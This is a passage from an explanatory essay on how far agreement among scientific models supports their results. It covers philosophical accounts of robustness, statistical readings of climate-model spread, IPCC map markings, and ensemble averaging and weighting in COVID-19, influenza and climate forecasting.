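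Weisberg thinks such conditionals are likely to be true, although he doesn't think robustness analysis itself confirms them. To apply one to a particular lake, an ecologist also needs evidence that the "if" part holds there and that nothing else overrides the effect. Stating the result as a conditional largely answers Orzack and Sober's objection, but only because a conditional is a weaker claim. The exponential models also support a true conditional, that a population with a constant growth rate and no limit will keep growing exponentially, but it is useless as a forecast because the real population has a limit.

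Modellers can prove such a conditional when the models share the same equations, as the predator–prey models nearly do. When models represent the same process in different mathematical forms, Weisberg says, scientists sometimes have to rely on judgement to decide whether the models share a core. Such a judgement is a much weaker basis for a forecast than a proof.

### The simplifications that remain

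Economists also make many assumptions just to keep the mathematics solvable, which philosophers call tractability assumptions. In 2010 Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni argued that if a result survives when economists replace these assumptions but keep the core assumptions, they should be more confident that the core produces it. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova replied in 2011 that robustness analysis is a way to discover hypotheses, not to confirm them, because some false assumptions always remain and any of them could be responsible for the result. All four predator–prey models in the table, for example, assume that the two species are evenly mixed, and none of the comparisons tests that assumption.

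A simple calculation shows that both sides are partly right. Suppose a model makes ten false assumptions, and there is an independent 10 percent chance that the result depends on each. The chance that it depends on none of them is 35 percent. Showing that three don't matter raises this to 48 percent, which is a real gain, but the result is still more likely than not to depend on at least one of the other seven. *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a defence of the 2010 argument, likewise argues that each successful replacement can add some confidence, but that high confidence requires showing that the result is independent of every false assumption. Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a match made in heaven?*, adds that tractability assumptions raise different kinds of worry, and that robustness analysis can't resolve all of them.

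Direct evidence can help with the assumptions that remain. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd made such evidence part of a broader idea, "model robustness". *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (Lloyd 2014) applies the idea to twentieth-century warming. The climate models share a causal core, the way greenhouse gases absorb and emit energy, but differ in how they represent clouds, ice and much else. Lloyd counts three things in favour of the core: the models reproduce the observed warming, experiments support the physics of the core, and separate observations support the varied assumptions around it. In one comparison, 14 models, run in 58 simulations, reproduced the warming.

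Lloyd thinks Levins and his critics were addressing different questions. Levins had in mind evidence for the models' assumptions, while Orzack and Sober asked whether agreement among the models supports their results. Lloyd is mainly concerned with what caused past warming, and a good explanation may be a poor basis for prediction. For example, exposure to the measles virus explains every case of measles, but most people who are exposed don't fall ill.

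Lehtinen objects that most of this evidence would support the core even if there were only one model, so it is unclear what the agreement adds. One answer is that the varied models show the simulated warming doesn't depend on a particular cloud formula. Modellers can also remove the core by running climate models without the increase in greenhouse gases, and the models then typically fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1 degree. This is probably more informative than adding another model that keeps the core, because it tests whether something else in the models could have produced the warming.

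### Ruling out rival explanations

To learn something new from each model, scientists need a way to choose which assumption to change next. In 2018, Jonah Schupbach proposed that a new way of getting a result is valuable if it can separate the hypothesis of interest from a rival that also explains the earlier results. Scientists should expect to get the result again if the hypothesis is true and expect it to disappear if the rival is true.

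Schupbach's example is Brownian motion, the jittery movement of pollen grains in water that Robert Brown observed in 1827. Einstein later explained it by collisions with water molecules, but one rival explanation was that pollen has a sexual drive. Testing inorganic particles helped distinguish between the explanations, because these particles have no sexual drive and still moved. Repeating the experiment with more pollen would not have done this, since both explanations predicted that pollen would move. Suppose the explanations were equally probable beforehand, and inorganic particles had a 95 percent chance of moving if Einstein was right and 5 percent if the rival was. Seeing them move would raise the probability of Einstein's explanation from 50 to 95 percent.

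Parker applies Schupbach's account to the global temperature record. Research teams estimate past warming from about a billion thermometer readings, but their methods differ, for instance in whether they fill in regions without data. They consistently find that the last decade was about 1 degree warmer than the late nineteenth century, which counts against the idea that the warming is an artifact of one team's method.

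Schupbach thought the account worked equally well for models, and the philosopher Eric Winsberg applied it to climate sensitivity. If a model gives a sensitivity above 2 degrees, the real sensitivity may be above 2 degrees, or the model's large grid cells may have produced the result. Modellers can halve the size of the cells and see whether the result changes, then change the cloud formula and check again. Ryan O'Loughlin objected that existing climate models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate one rival explanation at a time.

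Harris (2025) raises a deeper objection in *Robustness Reexamined*. A high climate sensitivity in the real world can't by itself explain a computer program's output, whereas molecules in water can explain why pollen moves. So the hypothesis must be that the sensitivity is above 2 degrees and that both models can detect this, not just by luck. Harris argues that this creates a dilemma when the models make incompatible assumptions, such as two different cloud formulas. If the difference between the formulas matters, at most one model can be right for the right reasons, so the hypothesis is false. If it doesn't matter, the second model was bound to give the same result, and there is no rival to rule out. Harris thinks a scientist who doesn't know whether the difference matters is no better off, because one of these problems must apply.

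The last step of this argument seems weak. A scientist who is unsure gives some probability to both possibilities, and agreement between the models then makes it more likely that the choice of formula doesn't matter. But that is a finding about the models. If they share some other error, the real sensitivity could still be below 2 degrees, so Harris is right that Schupbach's account doesn't fully justify drawing conclusions about the world from the models.

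Harris also doubts that agreement needs an explanation to count as evidence. Suppose a detective questions ten people, exactly one of whom saw a murder. The witness tells the truth, and the others each guess at random among five suspects. If the first five people all name the same suspect, the likelihood ratio in favour of that suspect's guilt is 6. If the first nine agree, it is 46, and if all ten agree, the suspect must be guilty. The evidence grows only because each new person might be the witness. If there is an even chance that none of the ten saw the murder, agreement among all of them gives a ratio of only 6. Forecasters usually face this kind of uncertainty since, as Parker argued, they rarely know that their set contains even one adequate model.

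### Learning from a derivation

In 2025 Sober and Orzack returned to the question with Brian McLoone. According to Lehtinen, they argued that existing accounts of confirmation by robustness rely on conditioning on tautologies, statements that logic alone makes true. Once a modeller has written down a set of assumptions, it is a matter of logic whether they imply R. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth T a probability of 1, and for any hypothesis H,

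P(H | T) = P(H and T) / P(T) = P(H)

so learning T can't change the probability of H. On this view, proving that the Volterra principle survives a limit on prey gives nobody a reason to change their mind about anything.

This would be correct for someone who was logically omniscient, meaning that they already knew everything that follows from their assumptions, but real people aren't. Someone who knows the rules of arithmetic may still wonder whether 1,003 is prime, and reasonably stops wondering on learning that it equals 17 × 59. McLoone, Orzack and Sober themselves invited approaches that depart from standard probability theory, and Lehtinen offers one for reasoners who are not logically omniscient.

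Lehtinen proposes two rules. When a modeller derives a result R from a new combination of assumptions, confidence that R needs each of them should rise. When a modeller derives R without some assumption, confidence that R needs it should fall, to zero if an earlier derivation of R used it. Suppose Volterra's result first came from a model in which prey can't hide, and someone then derives it from a model in which they can. The core gains support because it appears in both models, and the assumption that prey can't hide turns out to be unnecessary.

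The gain in confidence depends on how uncertain the modeller was beforehand. Suppose a modeller thinks there is a 50 percent chance that hiding places don't affect the result, and that if they do, the result has only a 10 percent chance of surviving the change. If the result survives, the probability that hiding places don't affect it rises from 50 to 91 percent. A modeller who was already 99 percent sure would end up 99.9 percent sure. Lehtinen therefore requires that at least one of the replaced assumptions might have mattered. Near-copies of a model, which differ only in ways nobody expected to matter, add almost no confidence.

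This answers the objection about tautologies, if we accept that probabilities can describe people who haven't yet worked out what their assumptions imply. But it supports only the link between the core and the result. Lehtinen calls this non-empirical confirmation and agrees with Orzack and Sober that it leaves the direct evidence for R unchanged.

Lehtinen adds indirect confirmation to reach a forecast. If the same core produces both the observed and the projected warming, and both results survive changes to the other assumptions, then the observed warming supports the core, which in turn supports the projection. Both results have to be robust, because otherwise the projection might depend on a false assumption that played no part in reproducing the past. McLoone (2023), in *How to Think About Indirect Confirmation*, argues that evidence for one consequence of a theory supports another only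 when certain probabilistic relations hold between them. One of his examples is Kepler's use of data on Mars's orbit to justify a claim about the Earth's orbit.

Lehtinen accepts that support gained in this way may never be very strong. In climate science, the strength of this support also varies from one projection to another. Models that reproduce past global warming through the greenhouse effect gain some indirect support for their projections of further global warming. Their projection of extra warming in the eastern Pacific gains much less, because most of them got the observed trend there wrong.

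## What the spread among models says about uncertainty

When models give different answers, the real outcome can still fall outside the range of those answers. The five models in the sea-wall example projected between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees of warming. The chance that the real warming falls outside that range is about 6 percent under one common assumption about how models relate to the truth, and 33 percent under another.

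### Two ways to read one set of models

On the truth-plus-error reading, each model's answer Mᵢ is the truth T plus an error of its own:

Mᵢ = T + eᵢ

The errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, so they tend to cancel in an average. If a typical error is σ, the average of n models is typically off by σ/√n, which shrinks towards zero as groups build more models.

On the exchangeable reading, the truth is one more draw from the population that the models come from:

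Mᵢ = μ + eᵢ and T = μ + e₀

Here μ is the centre of that population. Adding models gives a more precise estimate of μ, but the truth is still typically σ away from μ. No one could pick out the truth from among the models' answers by looking at the numbers alone.

On the truth-plus-error reading, the truth lies outside the range of n models only if they all err in the same direction, which has probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. On the exchangeable reading, the truth and the n models are n + 1 draws from one population. The truth is as likely as any other draw to be the lowest or the highest, so it lies outside the models' range with probability 2/(n + 1).

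| Models | Chance the truth is outside their range: truth-plus-error | Exchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 33% |
| 8 | 1 in 128 | 22% |
| 19 | 1 in 260,000 | 10% |
| 39 | 1 in 275 billion | 5% |

The choice also changes the uncertainty in climate sensitivity. Annan and Hargreaves calculated the earlier figure of 3.2 ± 0.3 degrees from 19 CMIP3 models using the truth-plus-error reading. On the exchangeable reading, the interval is √20 (about 4.5) times as wide, or roughly 3.2 ± 1.4 degrees. A sensitivity of 4 degrees is then quite plausible, whereas the truth-plus-error reading almost rules it out.

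Climate models' errors are positively correlated, which contradicts the truth-plus-error reading. If that reading were right, two models' errors would be uncorrelated. On the exchangeable reading, a model's error is Mᵢ − T = eᵢ − e₀. Every model's error contains the same e₀, so any two errors should have a correlation of 0.5.

This evidence refutes the truth-plus-error reading but doesn't establish the exchangeable one, since errors could also be correlated because the models share a flaw. Annan and Hargreaves suggest treating the models as independent samples from a distribution that represents scientists' collective understanding of the climate, an assumption they call more plausible but "still optimistic". Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2019), in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations*, find neither reading satisfactory and object that the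 exchangeable one treats the Earth as just another computer model.

### Rank histograms

Forecasters can use a rank histogram to test the exchangeable reading against past observations. For example, they might have maps of average temperature from four models and measurements at 100 places.

1. At each place, they sort the four models' temperatures and the measured one from coldest to warmest.
2. They note the rank of the measurement, from 1 (colder than every model) to 5 (warmer than every model).
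3. They count how many of the 100 places have each rank and plot the five counts as bars.

If the truth is exchangeable with the models, it is equally likely to take any rank among them, so the bars should be about the same height. Other shapes suggest particular faults, as these invented counts illustrate.

| Situation | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth exchangeable with the models | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
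| Models too close together | 38 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 38 |
| Truth-plus-error | 6 | 25 | 38 | 25 | 6 |
| Models too warm | 44 | 26 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

The histogram is U-shaped when the models are too close together, because the measurement often falls outside their range. It is dome-shaped when they are too far apart, because the measurement is usually near the middle. The truth-plus-error reading also predicts a dome, which steepens as models are added. Annan and Hargreaves reported in 2010 that histograms for the CMIP3 models' present-day climate were nearly flat, with a slight tendency towards a dome.

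A flat histogram is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the measurement falls outside the models' range at 40 of the 100 places, half the time above and half below, and is spread evenly over the three inner ranks at the other 60. All five bars then have a height of 20, although the models are too close together at the 40 places and too far apart at the 60. Neighbouring places also have similar errors, so 100 places may amount to only a few independent tests. Measurements contain errors too, so forecasters have to add similar errors to the models' values before ranking them.

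Even when a flat histogram correctly shows that a set of models was reliable in the past, the set may fail in the future. In the earlier population example, the exponential models' range included the true figure at time 20, but by time 50 every model was far too high. Katzenberger and colleagues cite a finding that how well climate models reproduce the past is only weakly correlated with how much change they project, so a model's good score for the present climate is little evidence that its projection for 2100 is right.

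One reason is that models can match the past in different ways. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* that a very sensitive model with strong cooling from aerosols (small airborne particles, many of them from pollution) can produce about the same past warming as a less sensitive model with weak cooling. Suppose greenhouse gases have added 3 watts of heating per square metre. One model subtracts 0.6 watts for aerosols and the other 1.6, roughly the range of current estimates. If both reproduce 1.2 degrees of warming, the first warms by 0.5 degrees per watt and the second by 0.86. Once greenhouse heating reaches 5 watts and the aerosols are gone, the first projects 2.5 degrees and the second 4.3. Because both models fit the past equally well, that fit can't show which projection to believe, or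 whether the truth lies between them.

### An allowance for what every model misses

Both readings leave out errors common to all the models. In 2013 the statisticians Rougier, Goldstein and House proposed a way to include them, which Sansom and colleagues later extended. The models still scatter around a centre μ with standard deviation σ, but the truth now differs from μ by a separate amount:

T = μ + Δ

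Statisticians call Δ the discrepancy. It represents everything that separates the real climate from what the models have in common, such as a process that none of them contains. Its standard deviation is κσ, where κ is at least 1. Setting κ to 1 gives the exchangeable reading, and a larger κ means the truth is likely to be further from μ than a typical model is. Adding models improves the estimate of μ but does not reduce Δ.

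Model results alone can't determine κ. Each model's answer depends on μ and that model's own error, while Δ appears only in the equation for the truth. Any set of model results is therefore equally probable whether κ is 1 or 5.

Observations of the present climate help a little, because they show how far the truth is from μ now. But Sansom and colleagues think the discrepancy probably changes slowly, so estimating it properly would take an extremely long record. There are also no observations yet for estimating the discrepancy in 2100. Forecasters therefore have to choose κ by judgement. Rougier and colleagues suggested 1.2 for surface temperature, and Sansom and colleagues note that larger values might suit processes that models simulate less well.

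With eight models and bell-shaped distributions, a κ of 1.2 raises the chance that the truth lies outside the models' range from 22 to 29 percent, and a κ of 2 raises it to 50 percent. A forecaster could not determine κ from the eight answers alone.

If the allowance for shared error is tied to the spread, it shrinks whenever the models' answers move closer together, whatever the reason. Suppose the five groups in the sea-wall example all adopt the same cloud formula, and their answers move from between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees to between 2.8 and 3.2. The spread and the allowance both fall to a quarter of what they were, although nobody has learned anything about clouds. Rougier and colleagues guarded against this by adding an amount that doesn't shrink when the models agree closely. That amount is also hard to choose, and Sansom and colleagues suggest that the spread within one family of closely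 related models might serve as a minimum.

Jewson and Hawkins (2018), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, approach the same problem through the correlation r between the models' results. An error that shifts every model's result by the same amount doesn't add to the spread, so the variance among the models is only a fraction 1 − r of the full variance. To recover the full variance, a forecaster has to divide the models' variance by 1 − r.

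| Correlation between models | Factor by which to widen the standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.75 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 10 |

A κ of 1.2 widens the spread about as much as a correlation of 0.3 would. Jewson and Hawkins tried correlations up to 0.75 on 15 models' projections of temperature in the United Kingdom, but wrote that they had no real idea of the right value and that it might be as high as 0.99. They added that the correction should apply only to differences between models, because chance fluctuations in one model's run are independent of those in another's.

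The only way they see to estimate r from data is to test forecasts on years the modellers haven't used. Modellers could tune each model to data up to 1980 and forecast to 2010, then repeat this with data up to 1985, 1990 and so on. This would give only four tests of a 15-year forecast, far too few for a good estimate, and the modellers would somehow have to avoid using what they already know about the later years.

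### Models that warm too much

The spread can also be too wide if it includes models that observations already contradict. Many climate scientists concluded that this was true of the CMIP6 climate models. According to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, the average CMIP6 model has warmed about 25 percent faster than the real world over the past 55 years, because some of the models are much more sensitive than earlier ones.

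In its 2021 report, the IPCC therefore estimated future warming by combining the CMIP6 models' projections with observed warming and separate evidence on climate sensitivity, rather than using the models' raw range. *GCMagicc v1* (Meinshausen, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2026) compares the results for warming from the late nineteenth century to 2081–2100 under SSP2-4.5, a middle scenario close to current policies.

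| | Low end | Middle | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC's assessed range | 2.1 °C | 2.7 °C | 3.5 °C |
| Raw CMIP6 models | 2.25 °C | 3.09 °C | 4.07 °C |

The IPCC's range is 1.4 degrees wide, and the models' range is 1.8 degrees wide. Almost all of the difference is at the top, where the IPCC's range ends nearly 0.6 degrees lower.

Researchers now disagree about whether this treatment of the hottest models was justified. The dispute is about the transient climate response, which is the warming a model shows when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1 percent a year. It ranges from 1.3 to 3.0 degrees in the CMIP6 models, while the IPCC's range was 1.2 to 2.4, with a best estimate of 1.8.

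Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates* that earlier researchers judged the models against an unusually cool period. Natural variability held down warming between 1981 and 2014, the period one influential analysis used. Correcting for this raises that analysis's estimate of the transient response by about 0.2 degrees.

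They also used satellite measurements, available since 2001, of how much sunlight the Earth absorbs and how much heat it sends back to space. Both have been growing faster in the models that warm more. Modellers commonly tune their models to the temperature record and to the difference between these two flows, but Gyuleva and colleagues know of no systematic tuning to each flow separately, so a match with the separate flows is harder to achieve by tuning. The models that match them most closely tend to be the more sensitive ones. Gyuleva and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence to estimate a transient response between 1.9 and 2.6 degrees.

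Boardman and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion three months later. They compared 31 models' warming since 1975 with observed warming through the record years 2023 and 2024, and estimated a transient response of 1.81 degrees (range 1.28 to 2.33). They don't think the recent heat is a reason to raise the IPCC's range.

The two teams disagree less about temperature than their conclusions suggest. Gyuleva and colleagues also get about 1.8 degrees when they use only temperatures from 1981 to 2024, even after correcting for natural variability. Their higher range comes from the satellite data, which give 2.4 degrees on their own, and from temperatures since 2001, which give 2.0. So the choice between the two studies should depend mainly on how much weight to give two decades of satellite data. Aris (2026), in *The world is on track to warm 25% more*, quotes the climate scientist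 Drew Shindell, who isn't yet convinced that these data are a good standard for judging models.

No model matched both the observed temperature trend since 1981 and the satellite trends, and only one family of models did when Gyuleva and colleagues limited both to 2001–2024. The models may therefore share an error in how they connect temperature with the flow of energy, and the mismatch in the Pacific is a possible sign of this. Both teams use the relationship between past trends and future warming across the models to work out what the observed trends imply, and a shared error could make that relationship wrong for the real climate.

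Aris's article overstates the study when it says that the models scientists had discarded for running too hot were right. The study's range still excludes models with a transient response near 3 degrees, as does Boardman and colleagues' range. The case for trimming the very top of the CMIP6 range remains good, but the case for excluding models between about 2.3 and 2.6 degrees is weaker than it seemed in 2021. Removing the hot models also doesn't correct errors that the remaining models share, so a forecaster still has to allow for a discrepancy.

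### What the markings on IPCC maps mean

Maps of projected change usually show the models' average in colour, which hides how much the models differ. The simpler maps in the IPCC's 2021 report therefore have diagonal lines over places where fewer than 80 percent of the models agree on whether the quantity will rise or fall. The report's more detailed maps use three categories.

| Marking | What the models show |
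|---|---|
| Colour only | At least 66% show a change larger than natural variability, and at least 80% agree on its direction |
| Diagonal lines | Fewer than 66% show a change larger than natural variability |
| Crossed lines | At least 66% show such a change, but fewer than 80% agree on its direction |

A change in a 20-year average counts as larger than natural variability if it exceeds 1.645 × √(2/20), or about 0.52, times the standard deviation of the yearly values. If a region's annual rainfall has a standard deviation of 100 millimetres, the threshold is about 52 millimetres.

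The IPCC marked its maps differently in 2013 and 2021, so readers who compare the reports need to check the legend. In 2013, dots showed where models agreed on a large change, and hatching showed where the average change was small compared with natural variability. Unmarked areas fell somewhere in between. On the 2021 maps, the models agree in unmarked areas.

How demanding the 80 percent rule is depends on how independent the models are. If 30 independent models each picked a direction by tossing a coin, at least 24 would agree only about once in 700 tries. If the 30 were equivalent to just five independent models, the rule would require at least four of the five to agree, which happens by chance 38 percent of the time. A plain-coloured area therefore shows only that most current models project a change in the same direction. They can disagree about its size, so a model that projects 6 percent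 more rain counts as agreeing with one that projects 40 percent more.

Diagonal lines on the detailed maps can mean that no change is expected, that a real change is coming but is still small compared with the usual swings from year to year, or that the models disagree about whether there will be one. Readers can easily mistake the last two cases for a forecast of no change. Crossed lines can mark places where a planner has more to worry about. If half the models project 20 percent more rain and half project 20 percent less, the average change is zero and the map shows the palest colour, although every model projects a substantial change. A water manager there would need to prepare for both floods and shortages.

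## Averaging and weighting models that are all wrong

When models disagree, forecasters usually report their average. The average tends to be more accurate than a model picked at random, but it keeps whatever error the models share. Forecasters have also tried giving better models more weight, which helps only if they can tell which models are better.

### How much averaging helps

Suppose N models make unbiased forecasts, meaning that their errors average zero in the long run. Each model's error has variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The error of the average forecast is the sum of the N errors divided by N. Its variance contains N terms of σ², one for each model, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair, all divided by N²:

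[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

Adding models shrinks the second term in the brackets towards zero but doesn't change the first. The variance therefore can't fall below ρσ², however many models there are. The table gives the typical error of the average (the square root of its variance) as a percentage of a single model's.

| Models | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.25 | Correlation 0.6 |
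|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 63% | 82% |
| 28 | 19% | 53% | 78% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 50% | 77% |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the first five models provide most of the improvement possible from averaging. If the models also share a constant bias b, the expected squared error of the average rises by b², and adding models doesn't reduce that either.

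A second formula needs no assumptions about bias or correlation. Let the forecasts be xᵢ, their average m and the truth T. Each error xᵢ − T equals (xᵢ − m) + (m − T). Squaring this and averaging over the models removes the cross term, because the distances from m add up to zero. Rearranging gives

(m − T)² = average of (xᵢ − T)² − average of (xᵢ − m)²

The squared error of the average forecast equals the models' mean squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. For example, if three models forecast 8, 10 and 12, their average is 10 and their variance is 8/3, so the squared error of the average is 8/3 lower than the models' mean squared error.

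| | If the truth is 11 | If the truth is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Models' mean squared error | 3.67 | 102.67 |
| Variance of the forecasts | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Squared error of the average | 1 | 100 |

In both cases, the squared error of the average forecast is 2.67 lower than the models' mean squared error. That is a 73 percent reduction in the first case but less than 3 percent in the second, where all three forecasts are far too low. The forecaster can calculate the 2.67 before the outcome is known but can't tell which case applies.

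The squared error of the models' average equals their mean squared error minus the variance of their forecasts, so it is never larger than the mean squared error. It can still be larger than the best model's squared error. If three models forecast 8, 10 and 12 and the truth is 12, the third model is exactly right and the average is off by 2. More disagreement doesn't always make the average more accurate. If the truth is 11, adding a fourth model that forecasts 2 raises the variance of the forecasts from 2.67 to 14, but it also raises the squared error of the average from 1 to 9.

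### Forecasts of COVID-19 and influenza

During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could measure the effects of averaging because they could check each forecast within weeks. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts from universities, companies and government agencies and combined them into an ensemble forecast, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths, one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks. They compared each model's average error with that of a simple baseline, which projected the latest week's deaths forward. The median model's error was 0.87 times the baseline's, the best single model's was 0.67 and the ensemble's was 0.66.

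Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, blame correlated errors for the ensemble's tiny advantage over the best model. They found an average correlation of about 0.60 between the errors of models submitted to the Hub. For 28 models with the median model's error, the variance formula gives

0.87 × √(0.60 + 0.40/28) ≈ 0.68

which is close to the ensemble's actual 0.66.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because Dudley and Eisenberg calculated the correlation from forecasts of cases one week ahead, whereas the scores are for forecasts of deaths, a quite different task. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) found that only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline when forecasting cases at the state level. If the errors of the death forecasts had a correlation of 0.4, the formula would give 0.56, and with a correlation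 of 0.8 it would give 0.78.

The formula also assumes that the models are equally good, but their errors ranged from 0.67 to 2.74 times the baseline's. The 28 models include the ensemble and the baseline, though the median is still 0.87 without them.

Dudley and Eisenberg also overstate how much independence would have reduced the error. They imagine 28 unbiased, independent models, each with 0.95 times the baseline's error, and divide 0.95 by 28 to get about 0.03. But averaging divides the variance by 28, so it divides the typical error by √28, which gives about 0.18. That would still be far better than 0.66, so their main point stands.

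Beating the best model is a demanding test, because nobody knew beforehand which model would be best. Cramer and colleagues report that the ensemble made the most accurate forecast less often than any other model. But it was the only one that ranked in the top half more than 75 percent of the time, and the only one that beat the baseline in every location.

The CDC's influenza ensemble ranked second in 2021 and fifth of 17 in 2022. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* reports a similar pattern across 32 countries. The ensemble of death forecasts beat at least three quarters of its component models in 30 countries but beat all of them in only 8. For case forecasts, the numbers of countries were 22 and 3. An ensemble is therefore a sensible choice when the choice has to be made in advance, even if some model usually turns out better.

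The ensemble was least useful when the models erred in the same direction. The models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while deaths were falling, and so did the ensemble. Case forecasts had the same weakness. Lopez and colleagues found that ranges meant to contain the true number 95 percent of the time contained it less than half the time as cases rose in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021.

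Dudley and Eisenberg want forecasting projects to reward models for adding new information as well as for being accurate. A less accurate model can improve an ensemble. If the ensemble and the new model are both unbiased and the new model's typical error is 25 percent larger, giving the new model a small weight will help as long as the correlation between their errors is below 1/1.25, or 0.8. But forecasters must estimate that correlation from past errors, and Dudley and Eisenberg acknowledge that correlations can change over time.

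### Why equal weights are hard to beat

It seems wasteful to give a good model the same weight as a poor one. In 1969 Bates and Granger worked out which weights minimize the error variance when a forecaster combines two unbiased forecasts. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, give the formula for any number of forecasts:

w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

Here w is the list of weights, Σ is the table of the errors' variances and covariances, and 1 is a column of ones. If all the variances are equal and all the covariances are equal, the best weights are equal. If the errors are independent, each model's weight is inversely proportional to its error variance.

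Suppose model A's errors have a variance of 1, model B's have a variance of 2, and the errors are independent. The best weights are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B, which give the combination an error variance of 0.67. Equal weights give 0.75, so the typical error is only 6 percent larger.

A forecaster who doesn't know the variances has to estimate them, and mistakes in the estimates can easily increase the forecast error by more than 6 percent. In this example, equal weights do better whenever the forecaster's estimate of A's weight is below 0.5 or above 0.83. If the errors follow a bell curve, that happens about 23 percent of the time with ten past errors from each model, and about 40 percent of the time with five.

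Correlated errors make the best weights much harder to estimate. Suppose model B's error variance is twice model A's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the best weight for A is 0.99. If the correlation is 0.9, the best weights are 1.6 for A and −0.6 for B. B's weight is negative because the models then tend to err in the same direction, with B usually further off, so moving A's forecast away from B's corrects it. But if a forecaster used 1.6 and −0.6 when the correlation was really 0.7, the error variance would be 1.38, compared with 1.24 for equal weights and 1 for model A alone. With 28 models, there are 28 variances and 378 correlations to estimate.

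Simple averages of forecasts have repeatedly done better than combinations with more sophisticated weights, which economists call the "forecast combination puzzle". Wang and colleagues describe simple combinations as consistently hard to beat. In the M4 forecasting competition, for example, a combination with equal weights came third for yearly data.

*Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) credits Smith and Wallis with the explanation that when the best weights are nearly equal, errors in estimating them can outweigh the benefit of using them. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) notes that the best weights can also change when the system changes. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that when two combinations use the same models, uncertainty in the models can easily outweigh the effect of different weights.

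In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) found that some forecasting teams went from among the most accurate to among the least accurate within a few weeks. They concluded that an equally weighted median was a good choice in such conditions. Weights based on past accuracy could also help where some teams had a stable record, and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub adopted them for death forecasts in November 2021.

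The Hub had already replaced the mean with the median in July 2020, because software errors or faulty data occasionally led teams to submit extreme forecasts. If four models forecast 8, 10, 12 and 1,000 deaths, the mean is 257.5 but the median is 11.

Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*, tested weights on three seasons of US hospital admissions. They gave teams more weight if their forecasts had been accurate over the previous two, four or six weeks, and combined the forecasts using either a weighted mean or a weighted median. The table shows the national forecast errors of two of the six versions, divided by the error of the unweighted median. Figures below 1 mean the weights helped.

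| Version | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean, two weeks of past accuracy | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Weighted median, six weeks of past accuracy | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |

The first version was the best of the six in 2024–25, but two years earlier its error was more than twice that of the unweighted median. The second version improved results for two seasons and then made them worse.

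Weights worked better for state forecasts. Both weighted versions that used two weeks of past accuracy beat the unweighted median every season, by 2 to 13 percent. Frutos and colleagues still think the unweighted median may be preferable until one weighted version does well more consistently. Long-range forecasters have a stronger reason to start with equal weights, because they may have no past forecasts to use in estimating better weights.

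### Weighting climate models

Equal weights have an obvious flaw when some models are near-copies, since a model that appears twice counts twice. Brunner, Lorenz and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying uncertainty in European climate projections using combined performance-independence weighting*, used a scheme that corrects for this and also favours models that match observations. The weight of model i is proportional to

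exp[−(Dᵢ/σ_D)²] / (1 + Σ exp[−(Sᵢⱼ/σ_S)²])

where Dᵢ is the distance between the model's simulated climate and the observed one, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j. The sum covers every other model j. The researcher chooses σ_D and σ_S, which set how quickly the weight changes with these distances.

The numerator is larger for more accurate models. A model at distance σ_D from the observations gets exp(−1), or 0.37, while one at twice that distance gets exp(−4), or 0.018, about a twentieth as much. The denominator reduces the weight of models that resemble others. If a model has one exact copy and is very different from every other model, the denominator is 1 + 1 = 2, so the model and its copy each get half the weight they would get alone. Like other measures based on similarity, this can also reduce the weight of two models that are alike because both are accurate.

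Brunner and colleagues applied the scheme to 79 runs of 37 CMIP5 models. They measured accuracy with six statistics of the climate from 1995 to 2014, including average temperature, rainfall and sunlight. Under a high-emissions scenario, the weights raised the projected end-of-century summer warming around the Mediterranean by 0.35 degrees and narrowed the middle half of the projections by almost 25 percent. Most of the effect came from giving little weight to about a fifth of the models, largely NASA's GISS family, which projected less warming. In northern Europe, the weights widened the spread by almost a third. A good weighting scheme should be able to widen the spread, since the unweighted models may be too close together.

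Nobody can yet check whether these weights improve projections for 2100. Brunner and colleagues instead used a model-as-truth test:

1. They choose one model and pretend that its simulation is the real climate.
2. They weight the other models by how well they match that model's simulated past.
3. They check whether the weights bring the other models' projections closer to its simulated future.
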